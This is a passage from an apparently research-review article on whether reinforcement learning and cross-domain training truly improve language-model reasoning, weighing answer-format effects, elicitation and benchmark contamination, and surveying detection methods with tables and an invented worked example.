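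- **A control with meaningless rewards.** The conference summary of *Spurious Rewards* recommends this control for reinforcement learning, along with tests on several model families. Researchers should repeat it several times, given how much Mao and colleagues' runs varied. If random rewards produce most of the gain, the correct answers used in training can't be responsible for that part.
- **The model's answers to each question, before and after training.** Other researchers can then check whether the gains are concentrated on questions that the base model could complete from a partial prompt.

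Two base models with the same score can respond very differently to training. Mao and colleagues used correct rewards to train two versions of OLMo 2 that both started at 3.5% on the word problems. The best run reached 8.5% for one version and 55% for the other. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can happen because the success of reinforcement learning depends on whether the base model already gives the desired behaviour enough probability. A study that compares two training methods should therefore start both from the same version of the same model.

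## Does training in one domain improve reasoning in another?

Domain separation can only reveal better reasoning if reasoning skills carry over between subjects. *D-COT*'s explanation requires that practice on supply chains and office politics helps with physics and chemistry. Several teams have trained a model on one subject and tested it on others. Scores often rise, especially in mathematics. But the largest gains come from models that have had only pretraining, which often fail to give a valid answer. In models that already answer questions properly, the effect is usually small and sometimes negative.

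### Four domains, one model

In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base four times with GRPO, each time on 5,000 problems from a single domain. The science problems were all multiple-choice. The logic problems were knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always tell the truth and the others always lie. The puzzle problems came from 36 other types of puzzle. The table gives accuracy in percent at the first and last training steps, with the gain in brackets.

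| Training domain | MATH-500 | GPQA | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 (+25.7) | 10.7 → 19.6 (+9.0) | 21.3 → 30.3 (+9.0) | 2.1 → 5.9 (+3.8) |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 (+20.8) | 9.6 → 36.9 (+27.3) | 22.3 → 25.9 (+3.6) | 1.5 → 3.9 (+2.3) |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 (+24.2) | 8.1 → 21.5 (+13.4) | 21.1 → 97.7 (+76.6) | 2.8 → 6.2 (+3.4) |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 (+18.2) | 10.7 → 29.2 (+18.5) | 20.1 → 32.9 (+12.8) | 2.3 → 29.0 (+26.7) |

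Transfer between domains was uneven. MATH-500 scores rose by at least 18 points whatever the model trained on, and training on logic helped almost as much as training on mathematics. The logic score rose by 76.6 points with logic training, but by no more than 12.8 with any other training. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had seen a great deal of mathematics in pretraining but very little of the other two kinds of problem, and that almost any reasoning practice could activate its knowledge of mathematics.

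Small differences in the table mean little. All four runs started from the same model, yet its initial MATH-500 score ranged from 36.4% to 41.8%, and each result comes from a single run. The difference on the logic test is far too large to be explained by this noise.

### Starting scores below chance

Qwen3-4B-Base started at only 8–11% on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%, so many of its responses probably contained no answer that the scoring program could read. Its scores match 16, 19 and 21 correct answers out of 197, which suggests that Yang and colleagues used nearly all of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions.

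A model that knows no science and guesses on four-option questions scores 10% if only 40% of its responses contain a readable answer. If training teaches it to always give a readable answer, it scores 25%, a gain of 15 points without any improvement in reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base still scored below 25% after training on mathematics or logic. After training on puzzles it scored 29.2%, but with so few questions the standard error is about 3 points. Only science training raised its score clearly above the guessing level, and that training also gave it practice with multiple-choice questions.

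Other tests of the same model confirm that the starting scores were too low. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base scores 30.6% on GPQA Diamond, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and 73.4% on MATH-500, which is higher than all four final MATH-500 scores in the table. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) reports 28.3% on GPQA Diamond after GRPO training on mathematics alone, which is no better than the untrained model with worked examples.

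It is therefore unclear whether training on logic or puzzles raised the model's mathematics score above what the untrained model would get on a better test. Training on mathematics probably did. In later tables, Yang and colleagues report that the mathematics-trained model scored 82.8% on MATH-500 instead of 66.3%, without explaining the change. They don't report matching figures for the models trained only on other domains.

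The order of training mattered too. A model trained on science scored 38.3% on GPQA, but fell to 25.4%, almost exactly the guessing level, after further training on mathematics. A model trained on mathematics first and science second scored 40.8%. The first model may have lost some skill in science, or it may have stopped choosing options reliably. The null rates would help to distinguish these explanations, but the paper doesn't report them.

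The prompt template can change a score by far more than any of these amounts. In *Can One Domain Help Others?*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on knights-and-knaves puzzles and tested it on MATH-500 with three templates. The model scored 73.2% with the template used in training, and 3.2% and 1.8% with the other two.

Their ZebraLogic results support the same conclusion. Qwen2.5-7B-Base scored 0.3% before training, 31.2% after training on code, and 34.6% after training on logic-grid puzzles similar to the test. Training on code can hardly teach a model to solve logic grids almost as well as training on similar puzzles does. The base model probably scored so low because it failed to present its solutions in a readable form. The instruction-tuned version's score of 31.5% without any of this training also suggests this.

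Training in two stages can separate gains due to answer format from other gains. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes models trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. The base model scored 13% on MATH-500, largely because it ignored the required answer template. Supervised fine-tuning taught it the template and raised the score to 55%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 65%. The 10-point gain from reinforcement learning is much harder to attribute to format than the 42-point gain from fine-tuning.

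### Transfer on newly generated problems

Newly generated problems test transfer without the risk of memorised answers. Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built *REASONING GYM*, a library of more than 100 programs that generate problems and check the answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category at a time and tested it on others.

Some of the transfer was large. Training on algorithmic tasks raised accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and in geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on logic raised accuracy on graph problems from 19.8% to 28.9%. But training on algebra or games lowered scores by about 2 points on ARC, a set of visual patterns written as text.

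The most curious gain came from training on games, which raised the algebra score by 21.8 points although the model learned very little about games. In a related test, a model trained on several games reached only 3.3% on a game it hadn't practised. It seems unlikely that a model could apply to algebra a skill it had barely acquired. More likely, the training changed how it approached problems in general, or how it presented its answers. The training reward included points for correct formatting, and the models learned to earn those points very early. The reported accuracies give no credit for format, but better formatting could still raise them because the marking program has to find an answer before it can mark it.

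Stojanovski and colleagues also trained two models on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems, and tested them on the published MATH benchmark. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct improved from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved only from 45.1% to 46.2%, despite training for longer. Given the evidence that Qwen2.5 models memorised many MATH-500 questions, some of the difference may come from recall. Qwen may also have had more mathematical ability for the training to bring out.

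### Which subjects benefit?

Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, ran a similar experiment with more domains and larger models. Their dataset, Guru, has 92,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic, tables, and simulation (predicting a program's output or the input it received). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time.

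The results match the uneven pattern in the four-domain study. Scores in mathematics, code and science improved after training on other domains, while scores in logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after training on the same domain. Gains from training on other domains were also much larger on easier tests, such as MATH-500 and HumanEval, than on AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test.

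A comparison of Guru-7B with other teams' models suggests that a model trained mainly on mathematics can score far higher on mathematics than on logic puzzles. Two 7-billion-parameter models whose training focused on mathematics scored 80.8% and 87.0% on MATH-500, but only 1.0% and 0.6% on newly generated zebra puzzles, the same type of logic grid as in ZebraLogic. Guru-7B, trained on all six domains, scored 77.3% on MATH-500 and 39.4% on the puzzles.

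However, the mathematics models' puzzle scores are suspiciously low. The test gives partial credit, so even filling in the grid at random would earn some points. A score near zero suggests that most of the grids were missing or unreadable. To reduce this problem in their own single-domain experiments, Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained each model until its scores levelled off, and checked that the pattern also held for the 32-billion-parameter model, which follows instructions better. Format is therefore less likely to explain the whole pattern, but a model that has learned one answer format may still fail to use another.

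Subjects that depend on knowledge and judgement benefit least. *Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with the versions they had started from, on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code, and fields such as law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 points in the domains each model had trained on and fell by 3.2 points elsewhere. Outside their training domains, 12 of the 18 models did worse, and the changes ranged from a loss of 27.9 points to a gain of 24.3.

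Published models differ in many ways besides their training domain, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small model that had already learned from a reasoning model's solutions, on 40,000 problems from one domain at a time. Training on mathematics raised its mathematics accuracy by 3.1 points and lowered its accuracy elsewhere by 1.8 points, although it helped with code. It did not help with knowledge-based subjects. Training on knowledge-based questions improved performance in mathematics but not on knowledge-based questions.

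Mathematics training raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere. The gain outside mathematics was statistically significant, whereas the Qwen-based model had a significant loss there. Hu and colleagues emphasise that the gap between the changes inside and outside mathematics was about 5 points for both models, and conclude that transfer is equally weak. But the difference in sign matters for whether domain separation can produce a real gain.

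### Games and logic puzzles

Games have little in common with a science exam. In *SPIRAL*, Liu and colleagues trained models by having them play tic-tac-toe, a three-card version of poker, and a negotiation game against copies of themselves. They then tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, and MMLU-Pro. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Starting model | Earlier training | Before games | After games | Gain |
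|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | Pretraining only | 34.0 | 44.5 | 10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Pretraining only | 39.5 | 49.6 | 10.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B-Base | Llama pretraining, then extra mathematics | 25.8 | 33.8 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Instruction tuning | 23.9 | 25.9 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Distilled reasoning | 60.4 | 61.8 | 1.4 |

Gains differed more clearly between base models and models that had already had further training than between Qwen and Llama. Base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the two models with further training gained 2 points or less. A base model has more to learn about how to answer a question, so it has more to gain from almost any training that rewards a clear final answer. The knights-and-knaves results from Li and colleagues follow the same pattern. Training on the puzzles raised the base version of Qwen2.5-7B from 56.4% to 68.4%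 on MATH-500, close to the 69.0% that the instruction-tuned version scored without the puzzles. The instruction-tuned version gained only 4.2 points from the puzzles.

Liu and colleagues argue that training on the games taught the models reasoning patterns that also work in mathematics. They had GPT-4.1 label 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models analysed a problem case by case in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, as one would expect if they chose methods to suit the problem. The patterns appeared in both domains, but this does not show that they caused the higher scores.

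In their other experiments, training against an opponent that moved at random made the model's performance collapse, and training against a fixed language model helped less than self-play. The choice of opponent should have mattered less if any kind of reinforcement learning were enough to bring out mathematical ability.

Puzzles have produced smaller gains when the starting model already did well. In *LogicPuzzleRL*, Wong, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on seven kinds of puzzle and raised its average on seven mathematics tests from 44.5% to 48.2%, but its score on MATH rose only from 66.3% to 67.3%. Its score on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 20.0%, a difference of two questions.

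The best case for transfer from puzzles comes from a model outside the Qwen family. Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, started with a version of Olmo 3 that had undergone supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning. They first trained it on a DeepSeek model's solutions to four kinds of puzzle, then used reinforcement learning on the same kinds of puzzle. Neither stage included mathematics problems.

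They tested the model on 100 difficult competition problems and counted those it solved at least once in 32 attempts. It solved 16 before puzzle training, 23 after learning from the written solutions, and 29 after ordinary reinforcement learning. A variant that gave extra reward for unusual correct solutions reached 36, but that figure is probably a little high because the team chose the saved version that did best in mathematics. Success on a single attempt stayed very low, rising from 1.5% to 3.2%.

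On AIME 2025, single-attempt accuracy rose from 9.4% to 27.0% after the model learned from the teacher's written solutions, and to at most 29.6% after reinforcement learning, so most of the gain came from imitation. The model seems to have learned habits that are useful in any subject. Its solutions to the difficult problems grew from an average of 2.8 steps to 19.6, and it went from almost never checking its work to checking it four times per solution. But the puzzles can't have taught the model the algebra or geometry it was checking, and Maniparambil and colleagues attribute the gain to better use of existing knowledge.

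### The same training on Qwen and Gemma

If mathematics training teaches a general skill, it should help different models in similar ways. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested this by training Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, an instruction-tuned Google model, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table shows some of their results, in percent.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
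|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (reading comprehension) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

Outside mathematics, the two models' scores often moved in opposite directions. In a second evaluation on GPQA Diamond, with 1,024 responses per question, Qwen's score rose from 36.7% to 46.0%, while Gemma's barely changed, from 39.0% to 38.6%. The models differed in more than family, though, because the Qwen model had only been pretrained and the Gemma model was already instruction-tuned. Qwen's 11.8% on reading comprehension suggests it had trouble giving answers in the expected form.

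In a supervised version of the experiment, Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma on 40,000 mathematics solutions written by Qwen3-32B. Qwen3-14B-Base rose from 42.4% to 56.1% on GPQA Diamond, while Gemma fell from 38.1% to 32.8%. Both models trained on the same solutions, so the quality of the reasoning in them can't explain the difference. The match between teacher and student may matter, as may Gemma's earlier training. A science gain after training on a related model's mathematics therefore doesn't show that the same examples would improve another model. This bears directly on *D-COT*, which also trained a Qwen3 model on text from a larger Qwen3 model.

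### Memory, elicitation or shared skills?

Memorised answers can explain only some of these results. They may have contributed to the gains on MATH-500, and they are consistent with the difference between Qwen and Llama on MATH. They can't explain better performance on freshly generated algebra or graph problems. The weak transfer to AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench is also consistent with memorisation, because models are less likely to have memorised newer tests, but those tests are also much harder.

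Elicitation explains more of the pattern. If a model learned a lot of mathematics in pretraining but doesn't use it well, many kinds of training could raise its score by getting it to work step by step and state an answer. Logic puzzles would need their own training if they were rare in pretraining. The strongest evidence comes from *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which compares reinforcement learning on mathematics with reinforcement learning on ordinary chat prompts, where a second model scores the responses. Across several models, the chat training improved mathematics and code nearly as much as the mathematics training did, even though chat prompts are unlikely to have taught much mathematical reasoning.

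The weak point of the elicitation account is that neither the four-domain study nor the Guru study measured how much of each subject the Qwen models had seen. Both papers infer that mathematics was common in pretraining and logic was rare. This is plausible, but the uneven transfer can't serve as evidence for the claim that is meant to explain it. Olmo 3's training data is public, so researchers could count the examples of each subject and check whether the count predicts transfer.

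If the models were learning general reasoning skills, mathematics training should also help with logic. In the four-domain study, it raised the logic score by 9 points, compared with 76.6 for logic training, so most of what the model needed for those puzzles was specific to them. Other evidence favours shared skills. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained Qwen model on BoxNet, a planning task with generated problems. The share of problems it solved in a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Better formatting is unlikely to explain the second increase, because a model with 1,024 attempts should produce a readable answer in some of them. GPQA can't provide the same kind of evidence because its questions have four options, and random guessing would find the right one at least once in 16 attempts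 99% of the time.

Skills and elicitation are also harder to separate than they sound. Cheng, Huang and colleagues propose a simple model in which a language model first chooses a strategy z for a question x, and then uses it to produce an answer y:

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes the strategies that work in mathematics more likely, including on questions from other subjects. In the idealised limit, the model uses only the set S of strategies that training favours for a question, in the same proportions as before. If M is the set of strategies that actually work for the question, the probability of choosing a working one becomes:

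P_after(M) = P_before(S and M) / P_before(S)

Suppose a model tries equations 20% of the time, works through cases 30% of the time, and relies on recalled facts the other 50%. Mathematics training favours equations and cases, so their shares rise to 40% and 60%, and recall falls to zero. The chance of a good start then doubles from 30% to 60% on a logic puzzle that requires working through cases, but falls from 50% to zero on a medical question that requires recall. This example depends on strong simplifying assumptions, and real training doesn't eliminate strategies so completely. But the example shows how the same training can help with code and harm performance in medicine without teaching any new strategy.

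Choosing a good strategy is part of what people mean by reasoning, so getting better at it is a real gain, even though it doesn't help a model carry the strategy out. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from models trained on artificial tasks and tested on mathematics. Training on a mixture of tasks gave the models a preference for using a problem's structure, but they still needed practice in the subject itself to execute accurately.

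*D-COT* is best compared with results for models that had already had extensive further training, as Qwen3-8B had. In the game experiments, such models gained 1.4 and 2.0 points on average. D-CoT's full gain on GPQA Diamond was 10 points, of which about 3 remained after credit for unfinished answers. The smaller gain would be in line with the game results, but the full gain would be unusually large.

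## Which other tests separate reasoning from remembered content?

A model that improves after training on an unrelated subject may be reasoning better, recalling memorised answers more often, or finishing more of its responses. To narrow down the cause, researchers can test the model on questions it can't have seen, where better reasoning should still raise its score but memorised answers are useless. They can also change how the model answers the public test, or give all the models they compare the same practice beforehand. Each method leaves some explanations open, so they work best in combination.

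### Altered versions of known questions

The florist problem is an altered version of the baker problem. It requires the same method, but a memorised answer to the original would be wrong. If training raises a model's score by 10 points on the original questions and by only 2 on equally difficult altered ones, most of the gain is probably specific to the original questions.

In GSM-SEM, Singh and colleagues changed the stories in 100 GSM8K questions but kept the numbers and answers. Language models wrote the new versions, either from the worked solution or by retelling the original. For example, a question about a spreading plague became one about a spreading rumour. Annotators checked every variant, and the researchers tested 14 models.

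| Change to the question | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Paraphrase | −1.2 |
| New names and numbers (GSM-Symbolic) | −2.4 |
| New story, all 685 variants | −2.3 |
| New story, 111 variants left by the strictest filter | −12.0 |

The strictest filter inflates the last figure because it removed every variant that three other models all solved. The remaining questions are harder than average, so a model with no memory of GSM8K would probably do worse on them too.

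Even the 2.3-point drop may have causes other than memorisation. Some of the new stories are harder to follow. In one variant, a shopper has 1% of her money left, while in another she has $11 left, and Singh and colleagues found that models often made more mistakes with percentages. Altered questions can also be faulty. The researchers found a GSM-Symbolic question that gives the weights of only three of the six cod a man catches.

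These variants keep the original answer, so a model that recognises the problem can still recall the answer, and an unchanged score doesn't rule out memorisation. Variants with new numbers detect memorisation better, and Singh and colleagues produced a few by accident. One original question asks how much water is in a mixture of grape drink and peach drink. The peach drink is four-sixths water, and the answer is 14 litres. A faulty variant makes the peach drink 60% water, which changes the correct answer to 13.4 litres. Singh and colleagues cite Llama 4 Maverick's response to this variant as an example of a model still arriving at the original answer.

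Testing a model on questions with changed numbers can rule out memorised answers as the cause of a gain, but not practice on the same type of problem. A model trained on hundreds of florist problems would do well on both the original and the altered questions.

### Questions written after training

Another test uses questions written after the model's training data ends. These questions can't be in the training data, but all the information needed to answer them may be.

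He and colleagues measured this with 901 claims that professional fact-checkers reviewed between October and December 2025. For each of six models, they flagged a claim if the evidence the model recalled closely matched the fact-checker's evidence on three similarity measures. They flagged 17.1–29.3% of the claims, depending on the model. Four of the models had known cut-off dates, all before the claims appeared, and the range for those four was 17.1–23.0%.

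Some of the new claims were about old events. One, published in December 2025, was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, but the cancellation happened in 2022. Other claims could be checked by combining old facts. A claim that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028 was new, but a model could reject it because he was born in 2006 and senators must be at least 30.

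The Senate example also shows that what counts as contamination depends on the purpose of the test. He and colleagues wanted to test whether models could find evidence online, which an answer from memory doesn't show. In a test of reasoning, combining two known facts to reject a new claim might be the skill the researchers want to measure.

When the models could search the web, all six did better on the flagged claims than on the rest. Gemini 3.0 Flash had the largest difference in macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each verdict), with 61.2 on flagged claims and 49.9 on the others. Both groups came from the same sources and months, so the date can't explain the difference. But claims about old events may also be easier to research, because more has been written about them, so the 11-point difference is an upper estimate of how much memory helped this model.

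A new science question can similarly be an old textbook problem with a new date. Test writers should therefore search for earlier versions of their own questions, even though this can mean discarding many of them. Only 154 of the 901 claims passed all three similarity checks for all six models.

### Tests with invented rules

A test can also supply all the knowledge it requires. For example, a question might define a ◇ b as 3a − b and ask for 4 ◇ 5. The answer is 7, and knowing facts about the world would not help a model find it.

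*KOR-Bench* (2024) applies this idea to five categories of task, using rules written or modified so that they wouldn't appear in common pretraining data. Each category has 25 rules with 10 questions each, for a total of 1,250 questions. Unlike RandomCalculation, which uses ordinary arithmetic, KOR-Bench requires a model to learn a rule from its description and apply it.

A gain on such a test is unlikely to come from factual knowledge, but the random-reward results on KOR-Bench's Operation category suggest that it may come from elicitation.

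The rules also stop being new once the test is public. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (October 2026) checked its 1,535 training tasks for overlap with 12 groups of benchmarks, including KOR-Bench's Cipher questions. It joined each cipher's rules to its question before comparing the texts. Including the rules is sensible because a model that has practised a rule has an advantage even on new questions about it.

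An invented-rule test is also limited in what it can show about another benchmark. If D-CoT raised a model's score on KOR-Bench, that would be evidence that it improves some kind of reasoning. But the gain on GPQA Diamond could still have a different cause, because chemistry questions require a model to recall the right facts as well as reason from them.

### Removing the reasoning steps

A model that has memorised an answer may be able to give it without any working. Lan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Reasoning*, used this to detect contamination. They started each open model's response with the words that introduce a final answer, so the model had to give the answer next. They told closed models to give only the answer.

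Some models can solve easy problems without writing out the steps, so the researchers also tested each model on a reference set. They created this set by having a language model reword each original question and replace its numbers with others of similar size. Two other models checked the result. In a sample of 200 reference questions, human reviewers found 198 correct and judged 187 to be as difficult as the originals.

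Lan and colleagues first tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct on MATH training questions, which its developers say they used. Without writing out its working, the model correctly answered 49.3% of the original questions, 43.1% of paraphrases with the same numbers, and 31.3% of versions with different numbers. The method still works on paraphrased questions, where completion tests are much weaker. When they gave the model the first 40% of each question, its completions matched the original MATH questions much better than the paraphrased ones.

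On GSM8K training questions, the model correctly answered 42.3% of paraphrases and 33.2% of renumbered questions without working. When it could reason first, it answered 94.6% and 96.2% correctly, so the gap disappeared. Comparing ordinary scores would therefore not have revealed the memorised answers.

Renumbering could also lower accuracy by making questions harder to solve mentally, for example by replacing round numbers with awkward ones. Two controls suggest that this isn't the main cause of the drop. On GSM1K, a test similar to GSM8K but published after the model's training, accuracy without working was 23.3% on the originals and 22.2% on the renumbered versions. When the researchers trained the same model on paraphrases of half of Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, the method detected strong evidence of contamination in that half and little in the other.

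Lan and colleagues convert the p-value of the gap into a "contamination confidence" C. For p below about 0.37:

B = 1 / (−e × p × ln p)

C = B / (1 + B)

B is the largest likelihood ratio by which the result could favour contamination over no contamination. If p is 0.01, B is about 8 and C is about 0.89. For someone who began with even odds, 0.89 is the highest reasonable probability of contamination, not the best estimate. C measures the strength of the evidence rather than how much contamination raised the score, so it also rises with the number of questions. In one test, a gap of 7.5 points gave a C of 0.888 with 200 questions, while a gap of 8.2 points gave 0.999 with 500.

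This method can show that a model has a shortcut from question to answer, but not that the model uses it when it reasons normally. On GSM8K, for example, the model did just as well on the renumbered questions once it could show its working. To study a training gain, researchers would need to run the test before and after training. If ordinary accuracy rises while the gap without working stays the same, stronger memorisation is a less likely cause, although the model may still have become better at using what it had already memorised.

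The current version also requires questions with numbers to change, so it would cover only part of GPQA.

### Suppressing memorised answers

Chai, Yu and Sakuma (2026), in *When Benchmarks Leak*, tried to correct a contaminated model's score during the test. A language model turns each token of a question into a vector before processing it. The researchers trained a small network to adjust these vectors slightly, by at most 0.001 per entry, so that the contaminated model's answers would resemble those of a reference model, which was the same model before the fine-tuning that introduced the leaked questions.

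They tested this on models they had deliberately contaminated. The clean version received the same amount of fine-tuning, but without benchmark questions. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama 3 8B on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

| Test items | Clean model | Contaminated model | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, leaked | 47.4 | 98.6 | 53.6 |
| TruthfulQA, not leaked | 45.2 | 92.8 | 55.3 |
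| MMLU, leaked | 57.6 | 92.1 | 74.1 |
| MMLU, not leaked | 54.9 | 66.9 | 53.6 |

The correction removed 88% of the inflation on leaked TruthfulQA items, but only about half on leaked MMLU items. It also lowered scores by 3–4 points on a benchmark that hadn't leaked.

Correcting for contamination can lower a score too far. An earlier method, which changes the activity of neurons associated with memorised answers, reduced a contaminated Qwen2.5 model's MMLU score from 90.5% to 41.6%, well below the clean model's 67.0%.

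Using the earlier version of the model as the reference is a more serious problem for anyone studying reasoning gains. If training had improved the model's reasoning, its answers would also differ from the earlier version's, and the correction would push them back toward those answers. For example, Chai and colleagues count the whole gain on items that hadn't leaked as contamination, but some of it could be a skill the model learned from similar questions. They didn't test whether the correction would preserve a known improvement in reasoning. Until someone does, the method is better suited to estimating a score without leaked items than to deciding what caused a gain.

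### Giving every model the same preparation

A model can also gain an advantage from practice with a type of test, even if it has never seen the questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and they don't consider it cheating. They propose giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

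One study tested 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K. For the same pretraining compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the scores of the older and newer models did not differ significantly.

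Another experiment suggests that the newer models' advantage on MMLU came more from familiarity with the format than from leaked questions. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage when the test scored each possible answer as a continuation of the text, but they had one when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. Memorised questions should have helped in both versions, unless the models had memorised them in only one.

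This approach has since led to two further studies. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) examined whether different benchmarks rank models in the same order. Across 61 models and 24 benchmarks, Zhang (2026) reports an average agreement (Kendall's τ) of 0.52 without preparation. A third-party summary of *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* gives 0.76 with preparation. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.52 means that two benchmarks agree on which model is better for 76% of pairs, and a τ of 0.76 means that they agree for 88%. Zhang and colleagues still recommend ordinary testing for measuring how well a model performs as released.

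Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, applied the idea to reasoning models. They used reinforcement learning to train each model first on one question with a known answer, and then on the benchmark's own questions, where they rewarded whichever answer the model gave most often. In the published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27.1 points. After every model had this training, the lead almost disappeared, although a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 stayed ahead.

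Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported reasoning gains come from familiarity with the task. That is plausible, but reinforcement learning may also teach the base model to reason better. If one student takes a course that another has already taken, and the two then score equally, that doesn't show the course taught nothing. The same objection applies to fine-tuning on 600,000 mathematics examples. Giving models equal preparation can show that a lead is easy to reproduce, but not whether the lead reflects familiarity with the format or reasoning skill.

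It doesn't remove memorised answers either. Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math's most common answers could make the model recall memorised MATH-500 answers more often. Wang and Heckel found similar scores on questions they had held out of the preparation, but the model may have memorised those questions in pretraining too.

### A worked example

Combining different training sets with different tests can separate more of these explanations. In this invented example, a developer trains two copies of the same model, one on science problems and the other on supply-chain problems, with the same teacher, response format and number of examples. The developer then tests both on a public science benchmark and on a new one written after all training data was collected. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the gain in brackets.

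| Model | Public test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44 | 40 |
| After training on science | 62 (+18) | 50 (+10) |
| After training on supply chains | 50 (+6) | 46 (+6) |

The 18-point gain on the public test can be divided into three parts:

- **General gain: 6 points.** Supply-chain training raised the score on the new test by 6 points. Leaked items and knowledge of science are unlikely causes, so the model probably learned a better answer format or improved its reasoning.
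- **Extra gain from the related subject: 10 − 6 = 4 points.** On the new test, science training helped by 4 points more than supply-chain training. Domain knowledge is the most obvious cause.
- **Extra gain on the public questions: (18 − 10) − (6 − 6) = 8 points.** Science training helped by 8 points more on the public test than on the new one, while supply-chain training helped equally on both. This points to leaked items in the science data.

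The developer can also compare the results with the pattern each cause would produce alone. The next table assumes each cause adds 8 points wherever it applies.

| Only cause of the gain | Science training, public test | Science training, new test | Supply-chain training, public test | Supply-chain training, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked items in the science data | +8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain knowledge | +8 | +8 | 0 | 0 |
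| Better recall of answers memorised in pretraining | +8 | 0 | +8 | 0 |
| Answer format | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |
| Transferable reasoning | +8 | +8 | +8 | +8 |

Learning the answer format and learning transferable reasoning would both produce the same four numbers, so this design can't separate them. The developer would need the controls described for D-CoT, such as a larger token limit and a model trained only on format. A third test with invented rules, a different answer format and a token limit high enough for the model to finish would also help, because better reasoning should raise that score too, but a habit of choosing a lettered option shouldn't.

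If the new questions resemble the public ones, a model trained on duplicates of the public test may improve on both, as happened with the MuSR stories. Its gain on the new test could then be mistaken for greater knowledge of science. A control benchmark on the same subject, but with a different type of question, could separate these explanations.

The 8 points attributed to leaked items have another possible cause. Science training, unlike supply-chain training, may help the model recall answers it memorised in pretraining. The developer could check this by removing the duplicates from the science data and retraining. If most of the 8 points remained, the memorised answers probably came from pretraining, or the search had missed some duplicates.

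The design also needs many questions. The scores before training cancel out of the last calculation, which leaves (62 − 50) − (50 − 46) = 8. If each test has 200 questions and each difference in brackets has a standard error of 2.5 points, the result has a standard error of √(2.5² + 2.5²), or about 3.5 points. The 8-point effect would be a little over twice its standard error, and the 4-point effect of domain knowledge would be only 1.6 times its own. Reducing the standard error of the 8-point effect to 1 point would take about 2,500 questions per test, which would be expensive if experts had to write them all. The developer should also repeat each training run, because these figures don't include the variation between runs.
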